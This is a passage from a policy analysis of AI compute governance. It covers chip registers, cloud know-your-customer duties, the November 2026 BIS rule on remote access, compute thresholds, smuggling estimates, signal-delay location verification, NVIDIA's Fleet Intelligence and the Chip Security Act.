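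A determined smuggler could still fake the electricity consumption. Using 60 MW for a year costs about $53 million at an assumed price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while 32,000 chips at $40,000 each are worth $1.28 billion. The smuggler could recover some of the electricity cost by using the power to mine bitcoin.

Satellite images are more useful for finding buildings that aren't on any list. An inspector could also compare a site's visible cooling equipment with the register and the electricity bill. But satellite searches are likely to miss many sites as small as 60 MW, and chips installed in an existing data centre leave no new building to see. The Malaysian government already has its list of 117 approved projects, so electricity meters may be the better source there. Official forecasts in Bloomberg's *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* imply that data centres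 will need about 2.5 GW in 2027. A 60 MW site would account for more than 2% of that, so its electricity supplier would know about it.

### Would a blockchain help?

No published proposal for a chip register appears to use a blockchain. CNAS and Avellar and Grunewald both propose that BIS keep a central register, and OHGOOD would be a single organisation with a database. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a "tamper-resistant, centralized database" that logs each chip's serial number, owners, declared use and transfers.

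There is still a reasonable case for a blockchain, because old entries in a chain of custody can become evidence of blame, which gives people a reason to alter them. If a smuggled chip turned up in 2028 and the register listed a reseller as its last holder, the reseller might bribe a clerk at a central database to add a fake sale dated 2027. On a blockchain, it would have to get many independent computers to accept the change. A smart contract could also require the buyer's signature before responsibility passed, and block the same seller from selling the same chip twice. Blockchains are good at preventing double sales, since Bitcoin's ledger exists to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

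A bitcoin exists only as an entry in the ledger, so nobody can move one without changing the ledger, but a chip can cross a border in an unmarked box while its entry stays the same. A blockchain would have kept listing the Southeast Asian company in the indictment as the owner of its servers, with valid signatures, long after the servers had allegedly reached China. It also would not reveal that a listed owner was a shell company.

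A chip register would also need someone who can change entries without the recorded owner's signature. Companies go bankrupt, lose their private keys and have chips stolen, and courts order them to hand over property. If only the recorded owner could sign a transfer and lost the key, the register could never show a new owner for those chips. A regulator could have the power to correct entries, but users would then have to trust the regulator, which removes much of the reason for using a blockchain.

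A public blockchain of chip ownership would let competitors watch a developer's purchases and guess when its next large training run would start. Recording only hashes of the chips' serial numbers would not hide them well, because the numbers are short and follow patterns. Anyone could hash every possible number and look for matches, unless a secret random value were added to each serial number before hashing. A permissioned blockchain, which only approved members can read, could keep outsiders away, but it would have to either admit rival chip buyers or exclude many of the companies whose transfers it records.

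To guard against backdated sales, a government could instead keep the register as a signed log. BIS, for example, could run the log and let each company see only its own entries, with NVIDIA, an auditor and a foreign export-control agency as witnesses. BIS could still correct mistakes by adding new entries without removing the old ones.

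## Cloud providers that must know who rents their chips

A register may show that a cloud company owns 32,000 H100s without showing who trains models on them. The cloud company knows more because it has to bill its customers. Banks must already do know-your-customer checks, which means finding out who their customers are and who owns them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that the US government put a similar duty on companies that rent out computing on the scale needed for frontier models. These companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. Renting is also easier to control than selling, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time but a seller can't recall a chip.

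### What a provider can see

Heim and seven co-authors developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argue that providers can work out how much computing a customer has used and what kind of work it was, such as a large training run or inference, without reading the customer's data or code. They say providers already have most of the information needed to do this.

The amount is the easier of the two. If a customer rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days, their bill will show about 69 million chip-hours. The provider can also measure the servers' power draw, which gives some idea of how hard the chips worked. Good measurements might expose the false compute figure in the earlier example, which an auditor could not detect from the chip count alone.

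A provider can look at the traffic between servers to identify the kind of work a customer is doing. In an ordinary training run, the servers exchange large amounts of data with one another at regular intervals, after every batch. Servers that answer users' questions exchange more data with the outside world, and their load varies with the time of day. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from this, because the model's many attempts at problems look a lot like answers to users' questions. A customer could also add dummy traffic to disguise its work. A provider's record of how many chips a customer had, and for how long, is therefore more reliable than its guess about what the chips were doing.

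### The proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect and verify details such as names, addresses and means of payment, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, so an American developer could have rented any number of chips from an American cloud company without appearing in these records.

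No final rule appears to have followed. A year later, *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) still referred to the requirements as a draft. By then, Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, which was the legal basis for the part about training runs. The part about identifying customers still had a legal basis because it came from an order Trump signed at the end of his first term.

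The government continued to ask for customer checks in other ways. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide, with conditions that depended on the buyer's country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the administration then imposed many of the same customer checks in individual deals with countries and companies.

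These deals left out much of the rental market. US rules stopped companies based in China from buying the most advanced chips, but apparently not from renting them in other countries. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the Chinese company INF Tech used 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre this way. If they were B200s, they could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about eight weeks at 40% of peak speed.

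### The rule of November 2026

BIS, the US export-control agency, put a rule into force on 19 November 2026 that is meant to end this practice. It is an "interim final rule", which takes effect immediately but remains open for public comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule's purpose is to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

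Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip if it knows the chip is going to a data centre that gives certain customers access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the US government's measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. These customers are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

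The duty continues after the chip is delivered. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it. Suppose a Thai company buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and later rents 800 of them to a company in Shenzhen. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, so the Thai company needs a licence even though the chips stay in their racks. American companies that run data centres abroad have the same duty.

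The rule also covers indirect access, so a customer can't avoid it simply by renting through an intermediary. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also needed when customers from other countries use the rented chips to train or supply models for companies tied to the listed countries. The rule might therefore cover a Singaporean firm that trains a model for a Chinese client. The only exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, and anyone who relies on it has to notify BIS.

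Data centres can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, because BIS adds together the computing at "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one. A digital connection is enough to link them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they provide to customers from the listed countries separate from the rest.

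### Checking customers' owners

"Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked this knowledge, a chip seller is expected to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as a duty to know the customer's customers. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries. BIS added this requirement so that companies could not escape the rule by reorganising or spinning off a subsidiary.

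If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This is an effective way to obtain records from companies outside the United States. BIS has few means of forcing an operator in Jakarta to open its files, but the operator needs its next delivery of chips, and its supplier now has a strong reason to insist on seeing the files first.

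The records mostly stay with the companies. BIS receives information when somebody applies for a licence, claims the exclusion for recommender systems or answers its questions, but it does not receive a regular list of every data centre's customers. A data centre has to check all its customers to find out which ones have owners in the listed countries, so it will probably collect details about French and Brazilian customers too. However, this part of the rule does not require it to report a French customer that rents 32,000 chips.

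Law firms differ on when ownership brings a customer under the rule. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster say the test is where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, while Jones Day includes companies "owned or controlled" by people in a listed country. The difference could matter for a Singaporean start-up whose founder is a Chinese citizen living in Beijing. Its headquarters and parent may both be in Singapore, but the provider would still find the founder's stake through the required checks.

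### Existing customers, and five more countries

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to the listed customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster, they may "face future export restrictions". The risk seems to be losing access to new chips more than being penalised for the old ones. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not said which prohibition such a licence would lift.

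BIS also says that some of these rentals were already illegal. A 2023 rule restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, without mentioning rentals. BIS now reads this as covering data centres in which such a company uses more than half of the computing, and says that companies that broke the rule should report themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, NVIDIA told data centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

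The half-share test is a poor way to limit training runs because it allows more computing in larger data centres. An operator with 64,000 H100s could rent exactly half of them to one Chinese company, and those 32,000 chips could complete a 10^26-operation run in 90 days. The same operator would cross the new threshold with about 1.2% of its chips.

The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips' intended use. BIS considers the risk of smuggling high in these countries, and Malaysia has proposed its own disclosure duty partly to reduce that risk. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each transaction to BIS.

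These reports are due on the first business day of the following month. According to a National Law Review summary (2026), they include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Together, the reports would give BIS a partial register of American companies' chips in the five countries. But the list does not include serial numbers, which inspectors would need. Because the reports record sales, they also would not show a later change of customer inside the data centre.

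The rule formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on exports of model weights. The repeal has some practical effect because a later administration could otherwise have started enforcing the old rule, as Morgan Lewis had pointed out. BIS kept a provision that applies US controls to certain chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are shipped. Without it, the customer checks would be easier to avoid, because TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan.

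### What 12 million TPP can train

A chip's TPP is:

TPP = 2 × M × L

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × M × L, where M is its peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions a second, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 counts each step as two operations. An H100 can do about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. At 8 bits it does twice as many steps on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. A TPP threshold therefore covers the same clusters when developers switch to lower precision, while a FLOP threshold, which the EU uses, begins to cover smaller ones.

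*BIS Buys a New Toaster* works out how many chips pass the threshold:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

It would take 750 H100s about 386 days to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. This assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP a second and reaches 40% of that speed in practice, for a total of 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Training at 8 bits would halve both times, but no developer would spend five years on a frontier run, since newer models would overtake it long before it finished.

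The threshold is far below frontier size. In 90 days, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.3% of a 10^26 FLOP run but nearly five times what Covenant-72B used. They would draw about 1 megawatt, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. If the INF Tech chips were B200s, they came to almost seven times the new threshold.

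A low threshold makes sense if the aim is to deny computing to certain companies, because it leaves a margin for mistakes. It would be an inefficient way to look for large training runs in general. A thousand chips can run a popular chatbot, a drug company's simulations or a bank's fraud detection, and officials would have to sort through many such customers to find the few that could train a frontier model.

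The measure also ignores how long the chips are rented, since TPP is a speed. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for three years would stay under the threshold and could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, over two and a half times the EU's figure. A company that rented 800 for a weekend would exceed the threshold but could perform only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. A rule meant to track training runs would work better if it counted chip-hours, which providers already record for billing.

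### Can BIS regulate renting?

BIS controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The dispute is over whether giving someone remote access to a chip counts as exporting or transferring it. WilmerHale cites earlier BIS guidance that the export rules did not cover providers of computing capacity, because they shipped no goods, software or technology to the user. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* traces this position back nearly twenty years.

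BIS can reply that the new rule still regulates chips, because a seller needs a licence to ship a chip for a forbidden use, and here that use is renting. This argument seems fairly strong when the seller knows about the Chinese customer before shipping. It is weaker for the Thai company in the earlier example, which already owned its chips and did not move them. The claim that such rentals have been illegal since 2023 is weaker still, because BIS had told companies nearly the opposite.

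BIS had also helped its critics by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the bill. BIS also announced, unusually, that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement inside the government. An operator that doubts BIS's authority may still obey, because winning in court would take years and the operator needs chips in the meantime.

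The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl. Freshfields notes that an earlier version had stalled in the Senate. *Remote Access Security Act* (Lawler, 2026), a version of the bill drafted as an amendment to the annual defence bill, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition depends on the user being foreign and the item being under US jurisdiction, so unlike the November rule, it could cover a rack of chips in Virginia.

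Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports covering rentals inside and outside the United States at once, warning that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones. The bill would let BIS require cloud companies to verify their buyers and end users, with civil and criminal penalties for those that failed, but it would not impose these checks itself.

The scope of this power is also disputed. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* proposes a definition of cloud services that includes managed services for developing or running AI models, and warns that, depending on how Congress words the law, BIS could gain control over foreigners' access to American models. A customer who sends questions to a chatbot is using an American company's chips through a network. Without a threshold, a law covering such use would extend checks from a few thousand large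 renters to hundreds of millions of people.

In early December, congressional leaders cleared three chip bills for the defence bill, but the Remote Access Security Act was not among them. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, contains remote access provisions meant to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Eastland reports that Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act, backed these provisions.

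Accounts of the bill differ on how long it would ban chip sales. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the Senate's July version would have banned exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. The Commerce Department would also have had to certify, before licensing less advanced chips, that the exports would not help unauthorised parties gain remote access. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version that would permanently ban both sales of the best chips to China and remote access to them. Eastland, writing three days later, says the sales ban would last at least 18 months. At that point, Congress had not released the final text or passed the defence bill.

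The wording Congress chooses will matter a lot for the November rule. If it forbids remote access outright, arguments about BIS's authority over Chinese renters abroad will become much weaker. If it only requires a certificate before certain exports, operators could still argue that BIS has no authority over rentals.

### What customers might object to

Businesses that rent computing power often want to keep their usage secret, because a rise in chip-hours can reveal that a company is about to train a new model. Defenders of customer checks can answer that a government needs only the customer's name, its owners, the number of chips and the rental period. The cloud company already knows all this, and banks give governments more sensitive details about their clients.

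This answer works well for a simple report to a regulator, but less well for the November rule, because some of the rule's terms depend on what the customer is doing. A provider has to know whether a system is "exclusively" used for recommendations, and whether a Singaporean customer is training a model for a Chinese customer. A bill doesn't show either, so the provider would have to ask the customer and rely on the reply, or inspect the work itself. Egan and Heim's scheme was supposed to make that inspection unnecessary.

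Under the rule, suppliers such as server makers may also need to see who rents from the cloud companies they sell to. Some of these suppliers rent out computing themselves or invest in companies that do. Letting an independent auditor check the customer files and give the supplier only a yes or no would reduce this problem, but BIS would have to accept the auditor's answer as "sufficient information".

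A signed log of the kind used for web certificates could help here as well. Whether a seller broke the rule depends on what it knew at the time of the sale, so a seller under investigation has a reason to make its record of customer checks look better afterwards. If it had entered a hash of the record in the log on the day of the sale, investigators could later tell whether the seller had changed the record or invented checks since then. The log would not reveal anything about the customer or show whether the checks were adequate.

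### Shell companies and small rentals

Criminals regularly use shell companies to get past banks' checks, and AI developers could do the same with cloud providers. A shell company in Singapore might have a local director, a local bank account and an owner who holds the shares for somebody else. It could rent 2,000 chips and pass the login details to engineers in Shanghai. The provider could notice logins from unexpected places, but the engineers could hide their location by routing their connection through Singapore.

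Large rentals are harder to hide behind a shell company. At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year. A salesperson is likely to wonder why a six-month-old firm with two employees wants to spend that much, and a provider that ignores the question may be aware of a "high probability" that someone else is behind the rental. Very few unknown companies could explain the $140 million rental needed for a 10^26 run, so these checks work better for frontier runs than for the smaller ones that the November rule also covers.

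A careful customer would split the rental among several providers. Suppose a Chinese company rents 757 H100s from each of eight unrelated providers and connects them over the internet with the methods used for Covenant-72B. At 40% of peak speed, these roughly 6,000 chips would take 48 days to complete a run of 10^25 operations. Efficiency losses from splitting the run eight ways might extend that to 72 days. A frontier run of 10^26 operations would need 43 rentals of 757 chips to match 32,000 chips, without accounting for those losses.

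The eight sites might well count as linked data centres, since they would share a workload. But each provider would see only its own 757 chips, so none would have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. The only way to detect the run would be to compare the providers' records. Banks report suspicious payments to a government office that can compare reports from different banks. BIS has no equivalent for computing, because the November rule leaves the customer files with the companies. A central office would need reports of rentals well below the threshold, such as those of 100 chips, and its files would be another target for spies.

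### Going to another supplier

A customer can leave a provider that asks too many questions for one that asks fewer. Cloud companies worry about losing business to less scrupulous competitors, and a government that regulates only its own companies could end up with less information than before. The November rule avoids much of this by basing duties on the chips. A data centre in Jakarta that uses chips subject to US rules has the same duties whether its owner is American, Indonesian or French. According to The Standard, NVIDIA said in July that the proposal in Congress to regulate remote access could have "a material impact on our business".

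Customers can still use data centres that run on chips from Huawei or other Chinese companies, and these would be outside BIS's practical reach. But Chinese manufacturers can't yet make enough advanced chips to meet domestic demand. The rule also narrows the ways factories outside China can make advanced chips for Chinese designers, so the supply may not grow quickly. China's foreign ministry has promised "necessary measures" in response to the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

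American data centres are a more obvious alternative. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not cover computing rented from them. That might not be a bad outcome for visibility alone, since a Chinese developer that moved its training from Johor to Virginia would use a provider that must answer an American court order. However, the provider would have no general duty to identify the customer or report the run, because the January 2024 proposal that would have created one is only a draft.

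Some customers may be able to buy chips instead of renting them. The same month the rule came out, a House committee chairman released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that 150,000 of them were for Tencent, and that none had shipped as of May. NVIDIA has since stopped shipments of the H200, the best chip it was allowed to sell in China. Had the sales gone ahead, Tencent might have owned 150,000 chips in China with no cloud provider checking how it used them, even though it would have needed a licence to rent 758 H200s in Malaysia.

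### Developers that own their data centres

Customer checks depend on the provider that keeps the record being separate from the customer, who would prefer a different record. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own buildings, and Meta also owns large clusters. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity each use part of it for their own work. If they checked themselves, the result would be no more reliable than a developer's own report.

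The problem is smaller for the November rule, because a company based in China that built a data centre in Malaysia and imported the chips itself would need a licence to receive them. The gap is large for a government that wants to know about all frontier runs, and it may grow as developers that now rent build their own data centres. A lender or a construction company could confirm that a building belongs to a developer but not what runs in it.

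Colocation falls between renting and owning compute. If a developer leased a whole building and filled it with its own chips, the landlord would know how much power the site used, and the supplier would know how many chips it had delivered. Neither would have the data on chip-hours and usage that an ordinary cloud provider has, so a regulator would need either the developer's own logs or records generated by the chips.

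## Checking where exported chips are

The simplest thing a chip can help to prove is roughly where it is. US export controls depend on location, since a sale that is legal in Singapore may be illegal in Shenzhen, but a register shows only the address that somebody reported. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes Reuters' finding that US officials secretly put tracking devices in chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China. Those trackers are no help once someone has unpacked the chips, whereas location verification is meant to keep working for years after delivery.

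### How many chips smugglers divert

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally, because people can count only the cases that investigators or journalists have found. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were as fast as an H100, they would be enough for 14 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

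Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The low end is close to the total from known allegations, so the rest of the range depends on how much smuggling nobody has detected. The true total would be twice the known one if half of all smuggling were undetected, and ten times the known one if 90% were.

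In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of NVIDIA's B300 chips, which need a US licence for sale to China, at internet addresses that appeared to be Chinese. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, an NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" and called smuggling "a nonfactor". But court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have discovered and charged. If the percentage refers to the world's stock of 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, half a percent would be 75,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two frontier runs.

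Lava acknowledged that its own evidence was weak. An internet address suggests where a chip is, but the owner of a chip outside China can route its traffic through China, and a smuggler can make a chip in China appear to be elsewhere.

### Timing an answer

Signal delay gives better evidence, because it depends on physical distance. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private attestation key and sends the signature back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took. The number has to be new each time, or the owner could collect signed answers in advance and store them on a computer near the server.

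Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The chip's distance from the server is therefore at most:

d = v × T / 2

Here v is the speed of the signal and T the time between the question and the answer. If the signal travels by fibre, an answer within 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 200 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server by fibre. A smuggler could cut this to about 17 milliseconds with a chain of microwave links, because radio signals in air travel at nearly 300,000 km a second. A cautious regulator would assume that higher speed, which raises the limit from 200 km to 300 km.

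Replies take longer than the minimum because cables don't run in straight lines, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the distance the server has to allow for. The server can't safely subtract a typical signing time, because a smuggler who found a quicker way to sign could keep the chip farther away than the server calculated. But it can send a hundred requests and use the fastest reply, since a genuine signature can't arrive sooner than the distance allows.

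The owner can add delay but can't remove it, so the test can show that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. A chip in Singapore could wait 100 milliseconds before answering and appear to be on another continent, but a chip in Shenzhen can't answer fast enough to appear to be in Singapore. This suits export controls, where the owner has to show that the chip is where it should be. A slow answer doesn't prove smuggling, because a congested network could also cause the delay.

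The nearest border that matters determines how close the servers have to be. São Paulo is more than 14,000 km from any part of China, so a server there could accept answers that take up to 90 milliseconds and still rule out China, even at the higher signal speed. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.4 milliseconds at fibre speed, which leaves little time for routing and signing.

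*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, puts the method's precision at about 50 miles (80 km). *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design note, gives a median error of under 100 km, depending on how densely the servers are spaced. To guarantee that a chip is within 80 km, a server would need a reply within 0.8 milliseconds. These figures more likely describe a best estimate than a guaranteed maximum. The estimate comes from comparing the delays to several servers with the usual delays on those routes. An owner can distort it by adding delay, but the chip will still be within the maximum distance calculated from the reply time.

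GPS is far more precise than signal delay, but its signals are too weak to work well inside most data centres, and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. IAPS concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that signal delay is harder to fake and still precise enough for export controls. It estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CNAS's programme of posted chips would cost about $11 million a year.

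The weakest point is the private key. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer the server's requests. Without the key, the computer can't sign, so it has to forward each request to Shenzhen, which noticeably delays the reply. But if the smuggler has extracted the key, the computer can sign replies itself, and the server will record the chip as being in Singapore, with a valid signature and a plausible response time.

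Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead, and their method picked out the right chip up to 100% of the time in small-scale tests. Those tests can't establish whether it could tell millions of nearly identical chips apart, as a worldwide system would have to.

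### Comparing the methods

The most detailed comparison is *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Tavenner, who interviewed Feldgoise, explains that they assessed five kinds of location check:

- visits to data centres
- inspections of chips that owners send in by post
- inspections by video
- software that keeps an inventory of an owner's chips
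- geolocation, which includes GPS, signal delay and estimates from the networks a chip connects to

The assessment required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and signal delay met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. This judgement of posted chips is less favourable than that of CNAS or Avellar and Grunewald, who both recommend them.

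The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that passed. Visits never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. Such simulations can cover a wide range of prices and smuggling rates, but the result depends on how the researchers modelled smugglers' attempts to cheat, and nobody has tested a large signal-delay system against real smugglers. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine signal delay with a few visits.

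The combination makes sense because many chips won't respond to a signal-delay check. An idle chip can respond if it is switched on, but not if it is in a warehouse, awaiting repair or switched off to save power. Chips in "air-gapped" data centres, which have no internet connection, can't respond either. A smuggler can leave a chip disconnected, and its failure to respond will look the same as any other.

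Suppose a register lists a million exported chips, of which smugglers have diverted 10,000. If none of the diverted chips respond to the delay test, and another 20,000 chips don't respond for innocent reasons, a third of the silent chips are smuggled. Inspectors who chose silent chips at random would need only eight checks to be 95% confident of finding at least one missing, compared with 299 if they chose from the whole register. The delay test proves nothing about any silent chip, but inspectors can use its results to decide which chips to check.

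This only works with a register of the chips that should respond, because otherwise nobody can tell that one is missing. It also misses smugglers who have extracted the keys, because their chips would appear among the 970,000 that responded. Inspectors should therefore check a few of the chips that responded as well.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

The largest existing system that could report chips' locations belongs to NVIDIA. In December 2025 the company announced a service, later named Fleet Intelligence, for data centres that want to monitor their own chips. NVIDIA described it as optional. Customers install a small program on each server, which sends data to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages.

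The agent can read a server's state but not change it. According to NVIDIA, it collects each chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use, errors and utilisation (how busy the chip is), as well as data on the server's processor, network and drivers. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it sends. They can also run it offline and have it write the data to local files.

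Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to detect tampering. According to NVIDIA, a separate NVIDIA service checks each chip's signed measurements of its firmware and configuration every day, or whenever the customer asks.

Attestation shows that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not where the chip is. According to NVIDIA's manual, the person who installs the agent types in a "compute zone", a label that groups servers by site, so an operator could enter "Singapore" for a server in Shenzhen. Attestation works only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the service can't verify the H100 or H200 this way.

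TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA, too, had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from its communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's later technical description of Fleet Intelligence covers inventory, health checks and attestation but not signal delay, so it is unclear how much of the demonstrated software is in the released product.

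Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an optional service is unlikely to catch smugglers, because they can decline to install it. NVIDIA then began to require it in some cases. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, a status that brings preferred access to new chips. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, these providers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery.

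TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA hasn't said what happens to a provider that refuses. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that NVIDIA has given neither a starting date nor the method auditors will use to check locations. If auditors use the typed label, the audit will repeat what the operator reported. If they use signal delay with signed answers, NVIDIA will have the main part of a working location system.

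Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. Even if each were as powerful as three H100s, they would make up about 2% of the world's AI computing capacity at the start of 2026. The announcement also applies to companies that have an account with NVIDIA or one of its partners and want to keep it, and a smuggler who buys through resellers and a shell company has no such account.

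### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, with "chip security mechanisms". These might include export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server, or software that confirms a chip's identity. Exporters would also have to report any credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

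The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It lets the Commerce Department choose among mechanisms such as signal delay, periodic site visits and certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. The alternatives would let air-gapped data centres comply, but they also mean that the law might never lead to signal-delay checks. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training who quotes the bill at length, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" visits need not be random, so an operator who knows the date could borrow chips for the day.

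The committee also gave the department more time, as Rehman's comparison of the two versions shows:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if the act becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Issue the rule on reporting | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
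| Require stronger mechanisms | Must, if appropriate | May, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The committee's version broadened the reporting duty. The 2025 version required a report when there was credible evidence of diversion. Under the committee's version, companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. If the mechanism is signal delay, the 30,000 silent chips in the example above could produce up to 30,000 reports, two-thirds of them about chips that were only switched off or in storage. BIS already has too few staff to follow up ordinary leads, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But the broader wording would stop a company from ignoring a silent chip on the grounds that nothing proves it was smuggled.

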